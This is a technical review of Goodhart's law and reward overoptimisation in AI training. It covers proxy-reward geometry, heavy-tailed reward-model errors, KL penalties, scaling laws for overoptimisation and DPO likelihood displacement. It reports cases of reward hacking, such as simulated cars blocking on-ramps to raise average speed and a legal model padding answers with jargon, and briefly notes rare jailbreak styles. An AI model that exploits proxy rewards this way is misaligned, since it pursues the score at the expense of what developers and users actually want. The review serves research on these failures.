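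The walk begins in a straight line along the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the target's, the target improves. Then the walk reaches a face of the solid and has to slide along it. In two dimensions, let θ be the angle between the proxy and the target, and let φ be the angle between the proxy and the line pointing straight out of the face, tilted to the same side as the target. If both reward directions have length 1, sliding a unit distance along the face changes the two rewards by

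proxy: sin φ

target: sin(φ − θ)

The proxy always gains, but the target gains only if φ is larger than θ. For a proxy at θ = 40° from the target, sliding along a face raises the target by 0.34 if φ = 60° and lowers it by 0.34 if φ = 20°. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy's gain per unit distance never increases along the path of steepest ascent. Later faces therefore tend to have smaller φ, so the target becomes more likely to drop as optimisation continues.

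Researchers tested how often further optimisation of a proxy reward makes the true reward fall from its peak. They used simulated environments: grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees, and random processes with up to 512 states. For each, they drew a true reward and a second random reward, and mixed the two to get ten proxies at different distances from the true reward. The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. It fell more often and further when the proxy was more distant and when the agent had more actions to choose from. The number of states made no significant difference.

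The 19.3% includes small drops and depends on how the researchers mixed the rewards. More importantly, they measured each drop from the peak to the end of optimisation, so the figure is the share of cases in which stopping earlier would have been better. The share that ended below the starting policy may be much smaller.

Optimising a proxy can give a very poor result even when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is very small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a problem with one very valuable goal, worth M, and an intermediate state that is useful only as a step towards it. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a long time in ordinary states before it can try again. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate state a reward of M/20. If the wait lasts 100 steps, pursuing the goal earns about M/100 per step, while staying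 in the intermediate state earns M/20. An agent that fully optimises the proxy therefore never reaches the goal. If all other rewards are zero, the angle between the true and proxy rewards is only 3 degrees. Geometrically, the solid is so thin in the direction of the goal that the path meets a face with an even smaller φ.

### What early stopping costs

The two formulas suggest when to stop. One usually doesn't know the target's direction, but may be able to put an upper limit, θ, on its angle from the proxy. If the proxy has length 1, its gain per unit distance is sin φ, and for angles up to 90 degrees this is below sin θ exactly when φ is below θ. The rule is therefore to stop as soon as the next step would gain less than sin θ per unit distance. Before that point, no target within the angle θ can fall, whereas continuing would lower at least one possible target. Karwowski and colleagues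 prove that the rule works in any number of dimensions.

If the angle is at most 40 degrees, the threshold is 0.64. On a face with φ = 60°, the proxy increases by 0.87 per unit distance, which is above the threshold, so training continues. On a face with φ = 20°, the proxy increases by only 0.34, so training stops.

In their experiments, this rule prevented every drop but gave up a lot of reward, because it guards against the worst target within the angle and the actual target is usually more favourable. The average loss was about 10% of the true reward in the random processes and 44% in the grids with a cliff. Among the cases where a drop would have occurred, their fitted line shows that stopping early typically lost more reward than overshooting would have, unless the drop exceeded about a fifth of the full range of reward. The fit is loose, but it suggests that the rule makes sense mainly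 where a drop would be unusually harmful.

The stopping rule also depends on a good estimate of the angle. If the true angle is larger than the assumed one, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Under a cautious assumption of 80 degrees, training must stop once the proxy's gain falls below 98% of its initial rate, which may happen at the first face. For large problems, the frequencies are also hard to estimate.

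Neth suggests the simpler approach of watching the target, stopping when it starts to get worse, and then looking for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether the target is going up or down, not its exact value. But he points out that even this can be hard to tell, because the optimisation's effects may be delayed or something else may have caused the change.

Stopping at the first decline also assumes that the target won't recover. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that, for a broad family of methods that select a model's outputs by a proxy score, the true reward changes direction at most once as the selection gets stronger, which would rule out a recovery after a peak. However, this needs some further condition to hold for the exponential reweighting described in the second section. Suppose four outputs have proxy scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, true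 scores of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and original probabilities in the ratio 1 : e⁻² : e⁻⁸ : e⁻¹⁸. At reweighting strengths of 0, 4, 8 and 16, the mean true score is 0.12, 0.79, 0.21 and 1.00. Someone who stopped at the first decline would get about 0.8 instead of 1.00.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. They reason that no objective fully captures what developers want, that no training process fully achieves its objective, and that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to make the result worse.

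The one-parameter example supports Maier and colleagues' claim about the breaking point, because its four loss curves are identical. But not knowing where the target peaks also makes it hard to choose the limit. Stopping at time 0.51 is ideal if c = 0.8, but if c = 1.5 it leaves the target at −0.49, worse than the −0.25 that full training would give. Where people can measure the target during training, they can find the peak by going slightly past it. A limit set in advance makes most sense where going past the peak does irreversible damage. Maier and colleagues have in mind the loss of control over AI systems.

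### Is overshoot the normal case?

Maier and colleagues also think that under strong optimisation, a target that keeps getting worse is plausibly the default. Others have found it surprisingly difficult to produce such a case on purpose. Part of the disagreement comes from using the name "Goodhart's law" for several different problems. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

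- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so choosing a high proxy score also selects for lucky noise.
- Extremal: optimisation leads to unusual states where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for.
- Causal: someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything.
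- Adversarial: other people with their own aims exploit the proxy. In a story about colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

The regressional kind is unavoidable with an imperfect proxy, but in its simple form it only makes the result fall short of the proxy score, without pushing the target past its peak. Suppose the proxy score is the goal value plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves around zero with the same variance. An option with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected goal value of 2, and one with a score of 10 has an expected value of 5. The expected goal value is only half the proxy score, but it rises with the score, so the highest-scoring option is still the best choice.

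John Maxwell makes a similar argument about gradients in the LessWrong discussion *how does gradient descent interact with goodhart*. If the proxy is the goal plus an unrelated error, each step follows the sum of their gradients. The error's gradient is as likely to help as to hurt, so on average the step still follows the goal's gradient.

Another contributor describes an experiment by a small group at a workshop. The group used one small neural network as the true utility function and trained a second on 50 of its values to serve as the proxy. They then moved random points by 50 steps of gradient descent on the proxy. The optimised points had lower true utility than random points with the same proxy score. But when the group trained the proxy to match the slopes of the true function instead of its values, the optimised points had higher true utility than the random ones. The path condition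 depends only on slopes, so one would expect matching them to help. Neither result shows an overshoot, because both compare the optimised points with random points rather than with their own starting positions. The optimised points may still have gained true utility.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is too high by the same amount everywhere still ranks all outputs correctly, so choosing by it can't systematically make them worse. The paper also summarises earlier work, listing four possible curves for the target: a steady rise, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate fall, and a fall followed by a rise.

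El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are (see the next section). Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign version, in which the proxy becomes less and less informative among the top options but the goal keeps rising.

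They show that the benign version occurs when the goal and the error together follow a bell-shaped distribution and the goal varies more than the error. If the goal has a variance of 4 and an independent error has a variance of 1, each extra point on the proxy raises the goal by 0.8 of a point, however far optimisation goes. If the error varies more than the goal and is high where the goal is low, raising the proxy can lower the goal. With a goal variance of 1, an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5, each extra point on the proxy lowers the goal by 0.25 of a point, so optimisation hurts from the start and the goal never rises to a peak.

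An imperfect proxy isn't enough to make the target rise and then fall. Something also has to change during optimisation, such as reaching a resource limit. *Constructing Goodhart* explains why this may be common in practice even though it is rare in random examples. A nail factory with a randomly chosen mould might be making nails that are far too big, so a push for more nails would also improve their size by making them smaller. Real factories have usually made all the easy improvements already. If a factory can make more nails only by making them smaller or weaker, any push for numbers harms something else. The push may still help overall at first if the factory was making too few nails, but if it continues long enough, it takes the factory past the best compromise.

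This argument fits the other results. In the one-parameter example, training did harm only if it started closer to the target's best point than the loss minimum was. In Neth's example, optimisation made the result worse only from the better starting point. A neural network with random parameters is so poor at almost everything that training it on any reasonable loss is unlikely to make it worse. Further training of a capable model is riskier because its performance can fall further.

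*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports such a case, in which a language model was trained further on legal questions with a flawed proxy reward. On a held-out set of 84 questions, its accuracy was 50% after 15 training steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, while the proxy reward rose. On a larger set of 320 questions, the final model, after 476 steps, got 141 wrong that the original model had answered correctly, and only 4 right that the original had missed. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

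## Is a proxy with a small average error safe to optimise?

One way to try to reduce the damage from a flawed proxy is to learn the proxy from data and check its accuracy before optimising it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, follows this approach in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to people's comparisons of pairs of replies, then train the chatbot's policy to score highly under that model.

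Developers can test the reward model on comparisons it hasn't seen, but the replies in those comparisons come from the same source as the training replies. The second stage moves the policy towards replies that this source rarely produced. The guarantees for classifiers don't cover this case, because they assume that the loss and the error rate are measured on the same distribution.

Suppose a question has 1,000 possible replies, all equally common in the data. One is worthless, with a true score of 0, and the rest have true scores between 0.5 and 1. A reward model scores every reply correctly except the worthless one, which it scores at 1.01. Its average error is only about 0.001, but a policy that always picks the reply with the highest reward-model score will pick the worthless one.

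### How small would the error have to be?

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, use the term error–regret mismatch for cases where a reward model has a low error on the data but the policy that is best under it has high regret. They measure error as a fraction of the range of true rewards, and scale regret so that the best policy under the true reward has 0 and the worst has 1. They call a data distribution safe, for a given error ε and regret L, if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

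Their first result is reassuring. If the data give every action in every state some probability, a small enough ε makes them safe. It is sufficient that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × D_min × L

Here R is the reward for a single action, J is a policy's total reward, γ is the factor by which each later reward counts for less, and D_min is the probability of the rarest combination of state and action in the data. For a single question, this simplifies to 0.71 × D_min × L.

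With the 1,000 replies, D_min is 0.001, so guaranteeing a regret below 10% requires an average error below 0.00007. The bound can't be much looser. If the best reply is worth 1 and the reward model scores a reply worth 0.9 just above 1 but scores the rest correctly, the average error is 0.0001 and the regret is 10%.

For text, this requirement can't be met in practice. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 words, so whatever the data, the rarest has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹⁴, and the error would have to be below 10⁻⁹⁵.

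In practice, developers have to accept some fixed error, ε. Fluri and colleagues prove that the data are unsafe whenever some policy with a regret of at least L uses only actions that make up less than ε of the data. A reward model can overrate those actions enormously and still keep its average error within ε. If at least 1/ε policies have a regret of at least L, and no two of them ever take the same action in the same state, then no data distribution is safe, because none can cover them all well enough.

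In his LessWrong summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as in a different language or with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of these styles will be very rare in the data. If the tolerated error is 1%, a hundred harmful styles are enough to make every dataset unsafe.

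RLHF usually includes a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting policy. With this penalty, a small enough error in the reward model guarantees a result better than the starting policy, unless the starting policy is already optimal for the penalised true reward. But for any fixed error and penalty strength, high regret is still possible if the worst policy's actions are rare enough in the data.

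Suppose the starting policy gives a worthless reply with a probability of one in a million, and otherwise gives replies worth 1. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy reweights each reply's probability by exp(score/λ). If λ is 0.1, a proxy score of 2.84 for the worthless reply raises its probability to 99%, but adds only 0.000003 to the proxy's average error under the starting policy. If the reply's starting probability is one in a trillion, the same result takes a score of 4.22 and adds only about 4 × 10⁻¹² to the average error. As the reply gets rarer, the score needed grows only logarithmically, while the added error shrinks almost in proportion to the reply's starting probability.

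Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this result for RLHF, with a reward model trained on comparisons of the starting policy's own replies. The data are unsafe if the starting policy gives every reply a nonzero probability and, for every prompt, gives at least one bad reply a low enough probability. Language models probably meet this condition, since they concentrate their probability on a tiny fraction of possible replies.

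All of these are worst-case results. One bad reward model is enough for a dataset to count as unsafe, even if no real training run would produce that model. For example, a neural network that has learned to score bomb instructions low will probably also score them low when they contain emojis. Fluri therefore calls the results "weak evidence" that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use, and suggests they may help explain jailbreaks, the prompts that get round a chatbot's safety training.

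### Light and heavy tails

How often a reward model makes very large errors matters as much as the average size of its errors. We saw that if the proxy is the target plus an independent error, and both the target and the error are normally distributed, choosing a higher proxy score always raises the expected target. That result depends on the shape of the error's distribution.

Suppose the target value v of an output is a whole number from 0 upwards, with a probability proportional to 10 to the power −v². A value of 1 is a tenth as common as 0, and 2 is a thousandth as common as 1. The average output has a target value of 0.09. In the light-tailed case, the errors have the same distribution as the target values. In the heavy-tailed case, an error of x has a probability proportional to 1/(1 + x)³.

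| Proxy score | Mean target, light-tailed error | Mean target, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.09 |

An output can score 10 with a value of 5 and an error of 5, or with a value of 0 and an error of 10. If errors are light-tailed, the first combination is 10⁵⁰ times as likely as the second, so a high score is good evidence of a high value. If errors are heavy-tailed, an error of 10 is only about 1,300 times rarer than an error of 0, whereas a value of 5 is 10²⁵ times rarer than a value of 0. Almost every high-scoring output then has an ordinary value and a large error. As the score rises, the average value of outputs with that score peaks at a score of 1 and then falls back to the overall average, even though the error is independent of the value.

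Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both cases. Suppose we select only outputs whose proxy score is above a threshold, and keep raising the threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and the target has a much lighter tail, the mean target of the selected outputs returns to the average over all outputs. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, though the proof requires a slightly stronger condition. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the target has no upper limit, the mean target rises without limit. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for the first case, since heavy optimisation leaves the target no worse than it was before, though no better.

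If the target has the heavy tail and the error has the light one, the target stays close to the proxy score even when the score is very high. Swapping the roles of target and error in the example gives a mean target of 9.9 at a score of 10 and 99.9 at a score of 100. Maier and colleagues similarly suggest, from results for particular families of distributions, that whether optimisation helps or harms depends mainly on the relative thickness of the two tails.

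Two traits can also stay correlated at their extremes if they share a cause. If the same thing inside a language model makes it both helpful and honest, then extreme helpfulness may come with extreme honesty. But a shared cause could just as well link helpfulness scores to flattery, so the argument doesn't establish which of these links training will produce.

The light-tailed guarantee also depends heavily on independence. If the target and the error are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 4, the expected target is a fifth of the score, however high the score. If the error is then removed from every output whose target value is below −1 or above 1, the proxy becomes more accurate. But almost all very high scores now come from the outputs that still have errors, so the expected target stops growing as the score rises. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. The correct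 limit is 1, because among the outputs that still have errors, those with target values near 1 need the smallest error to reach a given high score. This correction doesn't change their conclusion that the guarantee can fail without independence.

### Why a limit on KL divergence can fail

Suppose the proxy's error exceeds a large value t with probability 1/t³, so the chance of an error above a million is 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that raises this chance to 10⁻⁵ adds at least 10 to the mean proxy score, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.0003 nats. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise their mean by at most 0.024.

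Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high mean proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If the target is light-tailed, that policy does hardly better on the target than the starting one. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the target, and the target has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the target without limit. In the heavy-tailed case, they prove only that bad policies exist close to the starting policy, and training may not find them.

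Other measures of distance increase more when a policy makes a rare output much more common. One is the Rényi divergence of order 2, the logarithm of the sum of (new probability)²/(old probability), which is about 18 nats for the policy above. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the mean reward finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards.

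They also show that best-of-N is better controlled. Choosing the best of N outputs makes any given output at most N times as likely, so raising an output's probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ would take at least 10¹³ draws. The best proxy score grows no faster than about (ln N)^(1/θ), where θ is 2 for a bell curve and below 1 for heavy tails. Between N = 10 and N = 1,000, this limit rises 1.7-fold for a bell curve and ninefold if θ is ½. But the limit applies only to the proxy, and the target may still fall.

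Kwa and colleagues investigated whether the errors of real reward models are heavy-tailed. They tested a model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random words and word fragments, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts from the chatbot Llama 2. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on the random sequences, which were ambiguous.

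They then searched for inputs that Starling overrated. The highest-scoring one got 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, but Llama's probability of writing it was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that gave this input 1% of the time would raise its mean score by only about 0.02, while its KL divergence from Llama would rise by 13 nats.

These tests suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but they measured scores rather than errors, and no search can cover the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Light tails alone also don't make optimisation safe. Kwa and colleagues think that the error is probably not independent of the target in practice, and that this may explain why the target falls in experiments even when the scores are light-tailed.

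### Proxies that correlate with the target

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, drop the independence assumption and require only that the proxy and the target have a positive correlation r under the starting policy. In a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys as long as every car drives as a human would. When they trained the self-driving cars for average speed alone, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while the cars queuing on the ramps waited indefinitely.

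Let P be the rise in the proxy and T the rise in the target, each in standard deviations under the starting policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

T ≥ [P − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r

The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average, under the starting policy, of (new probability/old probability − 1)². Each probability is how often a policy visits a given state and takes a given action there. The bound applies only if everything the new policy does has a nonzero probability under the starting policy.

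Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case over all targets with the given correlation:

T ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

With r = 0.8, P = 1 and χ² = 1.25, the first bound guarantees a gain of 0.41 and the second a gain of 0.50. The second bound is stronger, but both are positive exactly when P exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²), so the second doesn't extend the region in which the target is sure to improve.

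That region is small. Suppose the proxy's scores follow a bell curve and we reweight outputs exponentially by score, as in the second section. Then χ² = exp(P²) − 1. With r = 0.8, the guarantee ends once the proxy has risen by 1.3 standard deviations, at a KL divergence of 0.9 nats. For it to hold up to 10 nats, the correlation would have to be within about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of 1. The target may well keep improving beyond that point, but we can't tell from the correlation alone.

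Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five environments. A KL penalty on actions, as in RLHF, limits how differently the policy acts from a reference policy in each state. Their alternative limits the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' distributions of states visited and actions taken. The table gives the true reward; higher is better.

| Environment | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visits |
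|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the result was worse than the starting policy in every environment. The insulin case shows why the states a policy visits matter. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step to save money stays close to the starting policy in its actions, but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A chatbot that gives a single reply has no later states, so limiting its actions is the same as limiting the states it visits, and the chi-squared penalty's small advantage there comes only from the choice of divergence.

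These results are medians of five runs at the best penalty strength for each method. Someone who can't measure the true reward would find it harder to choose that strength. Even with the penalties, results in the pandemic simulator fell well short of the −2.65 reached by training on the true reward.

### How the target rises and falls

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as the preferred one. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of these comparisons, optimised language models against the proxies, and recorded the gold score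 throughout.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N, one can calculate it directly. Rank all outputs by proxy score from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so that the rank u of a single draw is uniform. The best of N draws then has density N uᴺ⁻¹, and the average of ln u under this density is −1/N. Therefore

KL = ln N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

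This gives 0.64 nats for N = 4, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score's rise above its starting level fitted two curves:

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Setting the slope to zero gives α − 2βd = 0 for the first curve and α − β ln d − β = 0 for the second.

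| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | 2 times the peak distance | 2.72 times the peak distance |

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain from best-of-N peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws. The gain falls back to zero at 25 nats. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 at 20 nats and falls back to zero at about 148 nats.

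Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve is less satisfactory near the start, where its slope is infinite. OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

KL divergence grows at very different rates under the two methods, so a peak at 20 nats for one and 6 for the other doesn't mean that the first optimised more. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. In their set-up, adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as early stopping.

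Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Making the language model itself larger hardly moved the peak.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. Average error therefore seems to be a useful guide for comparing similar reward models trained on similar data, even though Fluri and colleagues show that it guarantees very little. A low average error still doesn't make unlimited optimisation safe, because a better reward model only changes where the true reward peaks before further optimisation lowers it.

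Independent, light-tailed noise can't explain why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to unfamiliar outputs. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that length is always good, and optimisation produces answers that are far too long. Collecting new comparisons during optimisation should help. Suppose one divides a distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each. If the constants stay the same, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gain of βd ln k. With the numbers above, four stages would raise the gain at the old peak from 1.8 to 4.3, but Gao and colleagues didn't test this.

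### What later work changed

The KL formula for best-of-N turned out to be only an upper limit. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, describe a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its KL divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many answers one draws, but the formula gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 draws because the draws repeat the same answers. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is off by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, so it works well for long replies but can badly overstate the divergence for short ones.

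*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula for the falling curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. If the true rewards of different replies are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats allow a gain of at most

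σ√(2 min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

where p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The advice that follows is to set the KL budget at roughly ln(pM). With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, that is 8 nats. A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

On this account, extra data raises the limit slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. The researchers tested the rule over this range with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge. For their smallest reward model, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and ln M explained 99.0%, too close to tell which is the better rule. The square root of M explained only 80.3%, which rules out much faster growth. The pattern also held when they added noise that reversed about a third of the preferences.

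The theory assumes that knowing one reply's reward doesn't help predict another's. Real reward models do generalise between similar replies. This could make comparisons more informative than the formula implies, but it can also produce shared errors, such as the preference for longer replies.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an agent that maximises a proxy for the true reward. In this model, a sufficiently capable agent does worse than one that ignores the proxy, unless the proxy contains an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward. But for any number of bits, however small, there is a proxy with that much information that an agent can maximise to improve on the present situation, if its capabilities are limited enough.

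## Do likelier answers and images turn out better?

A model's own probabilities can serve as a proxy for quality, as the separate reward models did in the last section. Developers check whether training has made preferred answers more likely, researchers rank image generators by NLL, and some text systems search for the most likely output.

### Preference training without a reward model

As in the last section, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and divides by a constant Z. If π₀ is the starting policy and π is the best one, solving for the reward of answer y gives

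r(y) = β ln [π(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z

Every policy therefore implies a reward for each answer, up to a constant. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits this implied reward straight to people's comparisons, so it needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. It assumes that people prefer answer w to answer l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The constant cancels, and the loss for one comparison is

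−ln σ(β ln [π(w)/π₀(w)] − β ln [π(l)/π₀(l)])

This is the NLL of people's choices, and it depends only on how much the better answer has gained relative to the worse one. Suppose β is 1 and the starting model gives each of the two answers 20% of the time.

| | Better answer | Worse answer | All other answers | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.693 |
| Policy A | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.288 |
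| Policy B | 2% | 0.02% | 97.98% | 0.010 |

Policy B has by far the lowest loss, but it gives the better answer only a tenth as often as the starting model. About 98% of the time, it gives an answer that nobody has compared with any other.

A milder version of this happens in real training, and researchers call it likelihood displacement. In *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), both answers lost probability as the small language model Pythia-410M learned to separate them. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same drop on test data.

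There is good reason to expect preferred answers to become less likely during training. Developers usually train the starting model, π₀, on those answers first. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* points out that if π₀ matches their distribution, moving to a new policy π changes their average log-likelihood by about −KL(π₀‖π), which can't be positive. The starting model is then already at the NLL minimum for preferred answers, and any move away from it makes them less likely on average. The second section's argument suggests that people like some nearby policies better, and moving to one of those would lower the likelihood of the preferred answers.

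### How win rates responded

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested whether making preferred answers more likely gives better models. They trained two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, on 62,600 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset and on a larger private dataset. They used DPO and two related losses, with six settings of each. A separate reward model compared the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other chatbots, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

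The best models were usually in the middle of the range for both the likelihood of preferred answers and the gap between preferred and rejected ones, and none had the highest likelihood or the largest gap. A curve with a single bend described how win probability against GPT-3.5-Turbo varied with likelihood better than a straight line did, cutting the typical error by 24% for the smaller model and 26% for the larger. With DPO, very large gaps coincided with falling win probabilities after about 1,000 training steps. Answer length doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since its correlation with likelihood was weak and not statistically significant.

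The judge here was also a learned proxy, but nobody trained the models against it, so they had less opportunity to exploit its errors than in the last section's reward-model experiments.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* describes a similar experiment with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models to summarise Reddit posts, using three losses and seven penalty strengths, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the starting policy grew, and also as the preferred answers became less likely. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost immediately.

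With weak penalties, the win rate usually peaked after the model had seen only a quarter of the data. The model had not yet seen any comparison twice, so memorising repeated examples can't explain this peak. For a given model size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implied rewards had any clear relation to the win rate.

Shi and colleagues suggest a warning sign that can be checked without a judge. They measured how evenly the model spreads probability over its ten most likely next words. At first the spread increased, as close alternatives to the preferred wording gained probability. With DPO it later began to shrink, often at about the same time as the win probability. They think the preferred words had by then become too unlikely and worse ones were taking over. The sign didn't appear with one of the other losses, where the spread kept growing while the ten most likely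 words together lost probability to the rest of the vocabulary.

### Should training keep preferred answers likely?

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace part of the displacement to the KL penalty. They prove that DPO's loss would be the same if the penalty covered only the answers in the dataset instead of all possible answers. For each answer in the dataset, the penalty is proportional to t ln t, where t is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. This is lowest at t = 1/e, when the answer has about 37% of its original probability. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as every answer in it, the best policies for this restricted problem reduce every answer in the dataset to that level or lower.

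They therefore replaced t ln t with ½(ln t)², which is lowest when the probability doesn't change, and called the resulting method SquaredPO. They used each method to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on comparisons of Reddit summaries, and GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries with the starting model's.

| Passes through the data | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
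| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

The DPO figures show the same overshoot on a newer model. Of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6% kept becoming less likely in every later pass, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. But SquaredPO's new penalty produced little gain, with win rates all within about one percentage point of 50%, which would mean no improvement.

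A simpler remedy is to add the NLL of the preferred answers to the loss. Shi and colleagues found that this mainly acts as another control on likelihood, so one can still set it too high. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports on training with such a term. In one version, the term worked as intended, keeping the implied reward of preferred answers within about 0.07 of zero while that of rejected answers fell to −14.2, but the model still got worse at some tasks outside its training. The paper also cites a comparison of 20 DPO variants in which none significantly outperformed original DPO.

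Generating fresh answers during training doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites experiments in which models moved further from their starting policy while their results stagnated or declined, whether or not the training method generated fresh answers.

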